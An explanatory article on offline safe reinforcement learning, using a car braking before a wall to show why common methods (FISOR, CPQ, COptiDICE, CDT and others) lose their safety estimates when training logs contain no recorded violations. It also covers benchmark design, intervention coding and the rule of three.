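# Learning safe policies from recorded data that contains few or no safety violations

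## What offline safe reinforcement learning is

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a fixed record of past behaviour to train a controller to perform a task well while staying within stated safety limits. It combines safe reinforcement learning, which adds constraints to the goal of maximising reward, with offline reinforcement learning, which replaces trial and error with an existing log of a person's or machine's behaviour. Researchers mostly intend it for driving, robotics, industrial control and medicine, where an error during a trial can injure somebody.

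A car heading for a wall can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The car travels at 10 m/s, its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second, and its controller makes a decision every 0.1 s.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the system is in some *state*, which for the car is its speed and distance from the wall. The controller takes an *action*, such as braking at half strength, and the system moves to a new state. The *reward* is a number that scores the step, such as the metres covered. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The car's state must therefore include its speed, because distance alone does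 not determine where the car will be a tenth of a second later.

A good policy earns a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor* γ, a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A *value function* estimates the return still to come. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a near-optimal policy is easy to recover from accurate values by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state. Algorithms usually learn Q recursively, setting the value of an action to its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the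 state it leads to. Each estimate therefore depends on the estimate for the next state, so an error in one spreads back to every state that leads there.

### A limit on average cost, or no violations at all

Safety enters as a second number. Each step carries a *cost*, usually 1 if the step violates the safety constraint and 0 if it does not. The task is then a *constrained Markov decision process*: maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a limit κ. In symbols,

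maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t and E is the average over runs. (Some versions drop the discount and add up the cost over a run of fixed length.) A *cost value function* does for cost what an ordinary value function does for reward. It estimates the total future cost from a state, or from a state and an action, under a given policy.

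A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still crash regularly. Suppose a policy drives the car into the wall on one run in ten, and each crash costs 1 and ends the run. The expected cost is at most 0.1 per run, so the policy satisfies any limit above that. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call such a limit a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a cap on cumulative cost does not directly guarantee safety throughout a run. A cost budget seems reasonable for wear on a gearbox, but it is poorly suited to collisions.

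The alternative is a *hard constraint*, which allows no violation at any step. Setting κ to zero expresses this, because costs are never negative and so their expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Wang and Zhang adopt this objective. From some states, however, no policy can meet the constraint, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the optimisation problem has no solution there. They treat such states separately and, once the agent is in one, aim only for the smallest possible violation.

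### Safe, feasible, and safe but infeasible

A car moving at speed v with maximum braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The car in the example needs 100/10 = 10 m.

To measure danger more finely than a 0-or-1 cost does, researchers use a *constraint violation function* h, which is positive when a state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, h could be how far the front bumper has passed the face of the wall, which is negative before the bumper reaches it. Such graded measurements often don't exist, so Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, build h from the recorded cost, setting it to −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation.

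They also give the definition on which much of the recent work rests. A state is *feasible* if at least one policy, starting there, satisfies the constraint at every future step. It is *infeasible* if every policy sooner or later violates it. (The usual tool for telling them apart is a *feasible value function*, which estimates the worst future value of h under the safest available policy and is positive at infeasible states.) At 10 m/s the car can be in three kinds of state:

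| Position of the car | Violation now? | Result of full braking | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m from the wall | No | Stops 2 m short | Feasible |
| 6 m from the wall | No | Hits the wall at the eighth step | Safe but infeasible |
| Past the face of the wall | Yes | Too late | Unsafe |

From the 6 m state, the car still has about 0.2 m to spare after seven steps of full braking, and the recorded cost is 0. During the eighth step it hits the wall at a little over 6 m/s. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, single out such *safe-but-infeasible* states, which satisfy the constraint now but will inevitably violate it within a few steps.

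Feasibility depends on the state, not on how the car is driven, so a careless policy can still crash from 12 m. The car can hold its speed for two more steps and then stop exactly at the wall, but a third step leaves it 9 m away, too close to stop. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at the fourteenth step. The cost marks only this violation, which comes well over a second after the decision that made it unavoidable.

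### Why learn from a log, and what goes wrong

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would learn to avoid a wall by driving into it, probably many times. In medicine, Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to treat patients with a half-trained policy, but hospitals already have records of treatments that physicians chose. Offline reinforcement learning uses only such records. The physician, driver, older controller or other source of the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward, the next state and, in the safe version of the problem, the cost.

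Offline learning is difficult because a policy better than the behaviour policy must act differently from it, so the algorithm has to estimate the results of actions that nobody took. The states and actions that the log covers are its *support*, and everything else is *out of distribution*. For example, a careful driver who always starts braking 30 m from the wall leaves no record of accelerating at 12 m. A neural network trained on that driver's log will still output a value for that action, because it outputs a number for any input, but the log contains no data to check the value against.

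Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values assigned to unfamiliar pairs of state and action. These values can be too high or too low, but the standard recursion for Q takes the highest value over all possible next actions, so it picks out the overestimates and passes them back to earlier states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation and policies that exploit value that does not exist. Training in the real environment tends to correct the mistake, because the policy tries the overrated action, does badly, and the new data lower the estimate. A fixed log provides no new data to correct it.

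Fujimoto and colleagues showed how bad this can get with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. They trained it without any interaction from three different logs:

- a million steps from another DDPG agent, with heavy random noise on its actions so that the log covered a wide range of behaviour;
- the experience of a second agent as it learned, with both agents training on identical data by the same algorithm;
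- a million steps from an agent that had already mastered the task.

The offline agent always did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The shared-data result is the most informative, because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same log. With the expert log, the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert did not take. Because the log lacked data on those actions, the agent's value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task, even though the data was good.

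Safety estimates have the same problem in the opposite direction. An algorithm that looks for the safest next action takes the lowest estimated violation over all actions. Zheng and colleagues warn that it can severely underestimate the danger if it may consider actions outside the log. Unfamiliar actions then look both rewarding and safe.

One way to avoid inflated value estimates is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to copy the recorded action in each state and doesn't estimate values. However, small copying mistakes can carry the policy into states that the log does not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues describe a known result about this problem. For a run of H steps and an error rate ε on states in the log, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, even when every recorded action is optimal. If the learner could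 also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors, the second bound allows one mistake, while the first allows 1,000 and so guarantees nothing, since the run has only 1,000 steps.

Other methods keep the value function but add constraints. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common approaches. The first ties the learned policy to the behaviour policy by limiting how far their action probabilities may differ. The second is *pessimism*, which gives low value to actions whose consequences the log does not show, for instance by learning a value function that stays below the true one. Most offline safe methods use some form of one of these approaches, in addition to their handling of cost.

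### The standard benchmark

Much of the field tests its methods on one collection of logs, which Liu, Guo and colleagues released with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The datasets are called DSRL and the accompanying library of algorithms is called OSRL, and papers use either name for the benchmark. It covers 38 simulated tasks with over 75,000 recorded runs: 21 tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium suite, eight from the similar BulletSafetyGym, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Researchers were still using it in November 2026, when Keswani and colleagues evaluated on it and Wang and Zhang ran 17 of its tasks.

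To produce these logs for the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulators by ordinary trial and error, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They kept the actions fairly random so that the policies would keep exploring. They then merged the runs and discarded those that clustered at similar totals of reward and cost. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver model. They wanted timid runs, reckless runs and plenty in between, so these logs differ from those a cautious operator would produce.

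The Safety-Gymnasium tasks come in two main families. In the navigation tasks, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, describe them, a simple robot called Point or Car moves about a flat arena. In Goal it must reach a series of target positions, in Button it must touch whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it must move a box to a series of targets. Cost comes from the things in the way. The robot incurs it by entering a hazard zone, hitting a pillar, or touching or displacing a fragile vase. For the harder version of Push, Xue and colleagues put the rule as staying at least 0.3 m from any hazard and not touching a pillar. (Circle is a further task, in which the reward is highest along a circular path that partly lies beyond walls the robot may not cross.)

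In the velocity tasks, five simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d) earn more reward the faster they move, but each violates the constraint above a certain speed. Reward and safety therefore conflict directly. In a navigation task, by contrast, a lucky starting position can leave a clear path to the goal, so a run can earn high reward with no cost.

These logs contain many violations. Liu and colleagues list the highest total cost recorded in a single run of each task. The lowest is 40, for a BulletSafetyGym car task with 200-step runs. The maximum is 100 for the Point robot's easier Goal task, with 1,000-step runs, and 400 for the Car robot's harder Circle task, with 500-step runs. The benchmark's tests are also lenient. They use cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 per run on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so where each violating step costs 1, a policy can break the constraint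 dozens of times and still count as safe.

Both Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues specify in their set-up that the data contain safe and unsafe runs. But the reason for learning offline is that violations are too dangerous to seek out, and an organisation that takes this seriously will have tried not to record any. Xue and colleagues give the example of a robot whose handlers halt it whenever it comes close to an obstacle. Its log contains no collisions, but some of its runs end in states from which momentum would have carried it into an obstacle if the handlers had not intervened. The equivalent for the car would be a test track with an arrester cable that catches it 6 m from the wall. The log would show a cost of 0 at both 12 m and 6 m, and then stop. To study this situation, Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe data from 17 of the benchmark's tasks. This raises the question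 of what an algorithm can still learn about danger without those violations.

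## Finding out what a log with few violations contains

The contents of a log with few violations depend on why the violations are missing. The operators may have acted safely, someone may have intervened before each violation, or someone may have deleted the violations afterwards. The cost column contains only zeros in all three cases, but the rest of the data differs a great deal.

### Where the violations went

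Consider three runs of the car, each starting 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s:

- In the careful run, the driver brakes fully at once and stops after 20 steps, 2 m short of the wall.
- In the late run, the driver holds the speed for three steps, brakes fully from 9 m and hits the wall at the seventeenth step of the run.
- In the cable run, the driver never brakes, and the arrester cable catches the car 6 m from the wall.

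The table shows what a violation-free log contains, depending on how it came to have no violations. It assigns the cost to the step that ends in the wall, following the convention Wang and Zhang assume.

| Why the log has no violations | Rows that remain | Safe-but-infeasible states among them |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour policy is cautious | All 20 rows of the careful run | None |
| An operator intervenes before the accident | The cable run as far as 6 m | Four, at 9, 8, 7 and 6 m |
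| Somebody deletes the violating steps | The late run without its last row | Fourteen, from 9 m onwards |
| Somebody deletes every episode with a violation | Nothing of the late run | None from the late run, but the cable run stays |

A cautious driver's log has the fewest violations. Every state in it is feasible, because the car stopped in time. But no row shows what happens to a car that brakes too late.

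Operators leave something more treacherous. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe data from fields such as robotics and healthcare as coming either from qualified policies or from an intervention mechanism that prevents catastrophic failures. The arrester cable is one such mechanism. A policy that copies the recorded action at 7 m arrives at 6 m, where the log ends and where, in deployment, there is no cable. (For this reason Li and colleagues note that behaviour cloning needs complete runs, without interventions or timeouts, if it is to stay within the data.)

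Deleting the violating steps has much the same effect. In the late run, it removes one of 17 rows and keeps the whole run-up to the crash, with every remaining cost at zero. Researchers often build their safe-only datasets this way. Li and colleagues removed every transition with a non-zero cost before one of their safety experiments, and *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) defines a safe dataset as one whose transitions visit no unsafe state, which is true of the 16 remaining rows. Xue and colleagues deliberately kept states of varied feasibility when they filtered the benchmark's logs.

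Deleting costly steps doesn't fully reproduce the effect of an operator who stops the robot before a violation, though. In the benchmark's navigation tasks, a robot can drive into a hazard zone and out again, so deleting the costly steps leaves a gap in the middle of the run but keeps the later steps, in which the robot drives away on the far side. A log from a robot that was always stopped in time would not contain those later steps.

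Deleting whole episodes is more thorough but wastes more data. It removes the late run's first rows, at 12, 11 and 10 m, although the car could still have stopped from all of them. But it keeps the cable run, whose cost is zero throughout, and any run that reached its time limit with the car 6 m from the wall. It also distorts the log when outcomes depend on chance. If worn brakes fail on one run in ten and somebody deletes the failed runs, every remaining row shows brakes that work.

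### How the end of an episode is recorded

An episode can end because the task is really over, because time ran out, or because somebody intervened. Many logs mark all three with the same "done" flag, and the learning algorithm treats them alike.

The difference matters because value functions learn recursively. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule for the number, or target, towards which each step moves the estimate:

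- at a true terminal state, the target is r, because nothing follows;
- at every other step, including the last one before a time limit, the target is the usual r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" describes treating a time limit as a true end as a common mistake, because it discards all the reward that would have followed. When time limits were not coded as true ends, an agent trained on the simulated Hopper robot in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

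A safety estimate uses the cost c in place of r. The last row of the cable run takes the car from 7 m to 6 m at a cost of 0. If the log marks 6 m as a true terminal state, the target is 0, the lowest possible future cost, and rushing at the wall looks as safe as parking. If the log marks a time limit instead, the target is γ times the estimated cost at 6 m. No row starts from 6 m, so the network has to extrapolate that cost. Extrapolation is still a poor basis for a safety estimate, but at least the log does not contain a false terminal state.

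A false terminal flag also distorts the reward estimate, in a direction that depends on the task. If the car earns reward for each metre, ending the episode early loses future reward, so the learner tends to avoid the cable. If it receives a penalty for each second, ending early avoids the remaining penalties, which gives the learner an incentive to drive toward the cable.

An intervention needs its own code because it involves two actions: the one the policy or driver chose and the one the rescuer substituted. The worst choice is to log the rescue as an ordinary step. The row would then start at 6 m with the car moving at 10 m/s and end with the car stopped. The learner would estimate that the starting state is recoverable, and the recursion would pass that favorable estimate back to the states at 7, 8 and 9 m. If the row also keeps the driver's action, holding the speed appears to have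 stopped the car.

Storing rescues as ordinary steps is still sometimes reasonable. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a system in which a human installer takes over from a robot when, for instance, its vacuum grip becomes unstable or a part binds during insertion. The system stores these takeovers as standard transitions, which concentrates the data on borderline states and the recoveries from them. If the installer controls the robot with the same commands available to the policy, each recovery is evidence that the state was recoverable. The system also timestamps every takeover to track how much supervision it needs, and these timestamps could be used to separate the rescues later.

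An arrester cable is different because the policy cannot deploy one. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, discuss rescuers that can do things the policy cannot, such as an external kill switch. For such rescuers, their guarantees also assume that wherever the rescuer would override the policy, the policy has another action that would not trigger the override. If the cable catches every car at 6 m, a car arriving there at 10 m/s has no such action.

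Wagener and colleagues also give a coding that avoids the false recovery. They end the run at the takeover, keep the overridden action instead of the rescuer's, and send the learner to an artificial state that it can never leave, with a penalty of −1. They designed this for training with live interventions, but an old log could be recoded the same way if it still holds the overridden actions. (*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the timing of takeovers, with −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step.) The learner then avoids the cable rather than the wall. To stop before a cable at 6 m, the car must brake from 16 m, so the policy gives up 6 m of usable track.

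### What a safe continuation proves

The rows that follow a state in the log can show much more about its safety than a zero in the cost column. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the log shows L further steps without a violation, replaying those actions from that state would keep the system safe for L steps again. Wang and Zhang call such a record a witness.

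In the careful run, the state at 12 m has a witness of 20 steps that ends with the car at rest, where it can stay forever. In the cable run, the same state has a witness of only six steps, the state at 9 m has one of three steps, and the state at 6 m has none. A short witness shows only that the log stopped early, not that the state is dangerous, since the state at 12 m is feasible.

Even a long witness doesn't guarantee that a state is feasible. In the late run, the state at 9 m has a witness of 13 steps but is infeasible. For one of their theorems, Xue and colleagues assume that every infeasible state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the actions. Under that assumption, any state followed by H* safe steps must be feasible. For a car doing at most 10 m/s, H* is 20, because full braking stops the car within two seconds and a car in an infeasible state hits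 the wall before then. We can therefore conclude from the careful run that the state at 12 m is feasible, but we can't conclude this about any state from the other two runs.

All of this fails if the log records a rescue as an ordinary step. Thirty rows of a car resting in the cable would give the state at 6 m a witness of 31 steps. Randomness also weakens the evidence. On a road with patches of ice, one safe stop shows that the car can stop from that state, but not that it can do so reliably.

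### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang designed their method, Monotone Viability Learning (November 2026), for this kind of evidence. It starts with the set of all states that satisfy the constraint now and shrinks that set layer by layer. A state stays in layer k if some action leads, without a violation, to a state in layer k − 1. Layer k therefore holds the states from which the system can stay safe for k steps. If the layers were accurate, the late run's state at 9 m would stay in for 13 layers and drop out at the fourteenth. Wang and Zhang prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the layers shrink towards exactly the set of feasible states.

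Using only the log, the method trains a neural network for each layer. A recorded step is labeled 1 if it involves no violation and its next state belongs to the previous layer, and 0 otherwise. The network estimates how often the recorded actions from a state are labeled 1, and the method drops states whose estimate is below a threshold, 10% in the main experiments. A mistaken exclusion is permanent and can cause earlier states to be excluded too, so the method keeps a state in layer k if it has a witness of at least k steps, regardless of the network's output. The log format distinguishes true terminal states from time limits, and a time limit alone does not count as a violation.

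The method met the cost limit of 10 per run on all 17 benchmark tasks. Its cost averaged 4% of the limit on the BulletSafetyGym tasks and 3% on the MetaDrive tasks, the lowest of the seven methods compared. Every method with a higher average reward had an average cost above the limit. On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, cost rose and reward fell when Wang and Zhang removed the protection for witnesses.

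But the method still needs recorded violations. If no step in the log has a cost or ends in a physical failure, every recorded state belongs to the starting set and every label in the first layer is 1. The first layer then excludes nothing, so every label in the second layer is also 1, and the same follows for every later layer. The state at 6 m therefore stays in. Witnesses cannot change this, because they only protect states from exclusion. The final safety check trains on the same kind of label, so it would learn to approve every action, and the resulting policy would only clone the highest-earning fifth of the runs.

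Wang and Zhang found that a quarter of the data gave similar results on three tasks, but their experiment doesn't bear on missing violations because it reduced the data overall rather than removing violations specifically. For an operator's log, coding each intervention as a failure would be more promising, because it would give the method some zeros to work back from.

### What a clean record says about the violation rate

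A clean log also supports a statistical claim about whoever produced it. Suppose that each episode has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others. The probability that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*.

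A thousand episodes without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3%, or 30 crashes in the next 10,000 runs. Smaller logs are compatible with much higher rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if the true rate is one in a thousand, it takes more than 2,995 trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

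The bound depends on conditions that real logs often break. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation. A thousand runs on one dry afternoon give much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. If somebody deleted the bad episodes, the bound is meaningless, because the log would be clean at any violation rate. If a cable was in place, the bound applies to the driver and cable together. For example, if the cable fired in 40 runs out of 1,000, the driver alone might have crashed in about 4%. In every case the bound describes only the behaviour policy, so it does not cover a new policy that acts differently and has no record yet.

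### Checks to make on a log

The order matters here, because a mistake at an early step spoils the later ones.

1. Find out what somebody removed. Ask the people who collected the data, and look for gaps in the step numbers and missing episode numbers. If only single steps are missing, treat the states just before each gap as suspect.
2. Sort the episode endings into true terminal states, time limits and interventions. Where the log has only a "done" flag, an episode of exactly the maximum length probably timed out, and an operator's notes or takeover timestamps may identify the interventions.
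3. For each intervention, check whose action the log holds and whether the policy will have the rescuer's means at its disposal. If it won't, cut the run at the takeover and keep the mark that somebody intervened.
4. Count the safe steps after each state, starting afresh at every gap, cut and rescue. Compare the count with the longest time that an accident could take to unfold, and label the states that fall short "unproven", not "unsafe".
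5. Count the violations and the interventions separately. If there are no violations and nobody has filtered the log, apply the rule of three to the number of independent episodes, never to the number of steps.

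## Why cost value functions fail without violations

Most offline safe methods will train on a violation-free log without raising an error. But they learn which states are dangerous from the cost column, and if that column contains only zeros, their safety estimate is the same for a car 6 m from the wall as for one 12 m away.

### A recursion with nothing to pass back

A cost value function Q_c obeys the same recursion as a reward value function. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with action a and cost c,

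Q_c(s, a) = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action. (If the outcome is random, the right-hand side is an average.) If c is 0 in every row, Q_c = 0 solves this equation for every policy, including one that drives straight at the wall.

Zero is also the only solution for the recorded pairs if the log contains every next pair (s′, a′). Let M be the largest absolute value of Q_c among the recorded pairs. Each value equals γ times another recorded value, so none can exceed γM in absolute value. Hence M ≤ γM, and because γ is below 1, M must be 0.

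That condition fails when the policy picks an action that the log lacks, and at the end of any run that stopped early. In the cable run, no row starts at 6 m. If the network outputs x for the 6 m state, the recursion sets the value at 7 m to 0.99x and at 12 m to about 0.94x. The data determine the ratios between these values but not x.

In a lookup table, x would keep its initial value, because no row ever updates it. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so training on the rows from 12 m to 7 m also changes its output at 6 m. This training pushes the output towards zero. If the network outputs x everywhere, the target in every row is 0.99x, so the output shrinks with each round of updates. The value at 6 m will therefore probably end up near zero too, with a small random error left over from initialisation. The same applies to accelerating at 12 m, which no run contains.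 These errors contain no information about the wall, but an algorithm that minimises estimated cost will still use them to choose actions.

The failure depends on the cost being 0 or 1. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) used simulated robots whose cost at each step is the torque in their joints, with a limit of 30 on the discounted total. Even a gentle controller uses some torque, so safe runs still contain a range of costs to learn from. A collision cost is 0 at every step of a safe run.

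### What happens to the Lagrange multiplier

Many methods bring cost into the objective through a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The policy maximises

V_r − λ(V_c − κ),

where V_r and V_c are its estimated total reward and cost and κ is the cost limit. Between policy updates, the algorithm adjusts the price by a small step size η:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(V_c − κ)}.

The price rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

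When the log contains no violations, V_c is 0 for every policy. With a cost limit of 10, λ then falls by 10η at every update. If λ starts at 1 and η is 0.001, it reaches zero after 100 updates, and from then on the policy maximises reward alone. With a limit of 0, λ stays constant, but the penalty is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In practice the estimates are not exactly zero, and under a limit of 0, small positive errors raise λ, so the policy is penalised more and more for noise in the estimates.

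*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains why errors in cost estimates do more harm than errors in reward estimates. Raising all reward estimates by the same amount leaves the best action unchanged. But the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so even a small underestimate can lead to unsafe behaviour. If the data contains no violations, the algorithm underestimates the cost of a policy that would crash by the full amount.

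BCQ-Lagrangian is a common baseline of this kind. *CORMA* (2026) describes it as a Lagrangian extension of Batch-Constrained Q-learning, which uses a generative model to propose actions close to the recorded ones and chooses among them. Once the Lagrange multiplier has no effect, the policy's only protection against unsafe actions is that it stays close to the recorded ones.

### The feasible value function fails too

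The feasible value function estimates the worst future violation instead of adding up costs. Zheng and colleagues learn it with the *feasible Bellman operator*:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

where V_h(s′) is the minimum of Q_h(s′, a′) over the next actions a′. The maximum carries the worst violation back along the path, and the minimum corresponds to taking the safest action at each step. The first term is small when γ is close to 1, and it ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer.

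Zheng and colleagues keep unfamiliar actions out of this minimum by using *expectile regression*. Its squared error penalises V_h more for being above a recorded action's Q_h than for being below it, so V_h settles near the lowest Q_h among the recorded actions.

Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 for safe states and 25 for violations. If the log contains a crash eight steps after the 6 m state, the operator gives 25 at the wall and −1 + 26γᵏ at a state k steps earlier. With γ = 0.99, the value at 6 m is about 23, which is positive, so the state correctly counts as infeasible.

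Now delete the violation, so that h is −1 in every row. Substituting Q_h = −1 on the right-hand side gives

(1 − γ)(−1) + γ max{−1, −1} = −1,

so a constant −1 solves the equation. Every recorded state then receives the lowest possible value and looks perfectly feasible, including the one at 6 m.

A graded h doesn't solve the problem. If every recorded h is zero or negative, the operator can never produce a positive value from recorded data, because it only averages these values and takes their maxima. It can even rank behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose h is minus the distance to the wall, and the log marks 6 m as the true end of the cable run. The closest the car comes to the wall is then 6 m in the cable run and 2 m in the careful run. Starting from 12 m, the operator scores never braking as safer, because the recorded distance stays larger.

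### What is left of each method

Zheng and colleagues built their method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), on these feasible values. It is a form of behaviour cloning in which each recorded action has a weight:

- exp(α₁A_r) if the state and the action both look feasible;
- 0 if the state looks feasible but the action does not;
- exp(−α₂A_h) if the state looks infeasible.

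Here A_r, the *advantage*, is how much more reward the action earns than the state's estimated value, and A_h is the same comparison for violations. α₁ and α₂ set how strongly these two quantities affect the weights. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, learns to reproduce the weighted data.

On a clean log, every state and action looks feasible, so FISOR applies only the first weight and reduces to cloning that favours high-reward actions. Suppose the car earns reward for each metre, and the log contains the careful run and the late run without its last row. From 12 m, holding the speed leads to 11.8 m of recorded travel and braking leads to 10 m. FISOR therefore gives more weight to the start of the late run, which ended in a crash.

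FOCAL, a newer method that Keswani and colleagues published in November 2026, also needs recorded violations. It trains its policy to raise reward in feasible states and reduce violations in infeasible ones, while staying close to the recorded action in both. With V_h = −1 everywhere, every state counts as feasible, so the policy is never trained to reduce violations. FOCAL also uses V_h to set how widely it samples actions, narrowing the range near danger. A value of −1 gives the widest range, so the policy would be at its least cautious in every state.

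*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, which has two stages. The first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative network that converts a random vector into an action suited to the current state. Training weights each recorded action by exp(λ(V_c − Q_c)), where λ is a fixed setting, so that the network mostly reproduces low-cost actions. The second stage searches for high reward among the actions this network can produce. If all recorded costs are zero, V_c and Q_c are both zero, and every action has weight exp(0) = 1. The network meant to produce safe actions then imitates all the logged actions equally, and the second stage looks for the most rewarding behaviour among them.

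*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) describes CAPS, which trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost and switches between them during deployment. At each decision, CAPS discards every proposed action whose estimated future cost, added to the cost so far, exceeds the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If the data contains no violations, the cost advantages are zero. In the version built on expectile regression, the intermediate policies then all train on the same objective as the pure reward policy, and the policy meant to minimise cost only imitates the recorded behaviour. No action fails the cost test, so CAPS takes whichever one has the highest estimated reward.

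This changes only after a real violation. If the limit is 0 and the car incurs a cost of 1, every action fails the test for the rest of the run. CAPS then chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost, but the estimates are all zero apart from noise, so the choice is arbitrary.

### A penalty on unfamiliar actions

Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, in theory keeps more of its protection without violations in the data. An extra term in the training of its cost function raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the log. A variational autoencoder identifies these actions. When CPQ learns reward values, it counts the value of a next action only if that action's estimated cost is within the limit l, and otherwise uses 0. The policy maximises reward values filtered in the same way.

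With zero recorded costs and a positive limit, all recorded actions pass this filter and only unfamiliar ones can fail it. CPQ would therefore discourage accelerating at 12 m, which the log lacks, but not holding the speed at 7 m, which the cable run contains. (Replacing a value with 0 is a penalty only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume.)

Even this protection disappears when the limit is 0. Xu and colleagues stop raising the cost of unfamiliar actions once it reaches 1.5 times the limit, which is also 0. Familiar and unfamiliar actions then have the same target, so whether an action passes depends on whether a small error is positive or negative.

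### An upper bound that is also zero

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) optimises how often the new policy visits each state-action pair, expressed as a ratio w(s, a) of the new frequency to the frequency in the log. It estimates the new policy's cost as the average of w × c over the log, without a separate cost value function for actions.

This estimate could be too low, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound. They reweight the recorded samples to make the cost as high as possible, while keeping the weights close to the original data and consistent with how states follow one another. If the log contains no violations, every recorded cost is zero, so the upper bound is also zero, however cautious the setting.

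The rule of three gives a more sensible answer for the behaviour policy because its bound never reaches zero. COptiDICE's bound covers only uncertainty about how common the recorded events are, so it leaves out events that could happen but do not appear in the data.

With the cost term gone, COptiDICE reduces to OptiDICE, an earlier method for tasks without constraints. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its objective as

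maximise E_d[r] − α Σ d_D f(d/d_D),

where d and d_D are the visit frequencies of the new policy and the log, and the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The second term is an *f-divergence*, which grows as the two sets of frequencies move apart. COptiDICE thus continues to penalise departures from the data, but treats a recorded approach to the wall like any other recorded behaviour.

### Asking a sequence model for zero cost

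The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues predicts actions without estimating a cost value. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and predicts the next action from recent states and actions and two targets: the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. During training, these targets are the totals that the recorded run went on to accumulate. The loss is lower when the network predicts the recorded action well and when the policy keeps some randomness. At deployment, a user can set a high reward target and a low cost target and hope that the network has learned which actions go with that combination.

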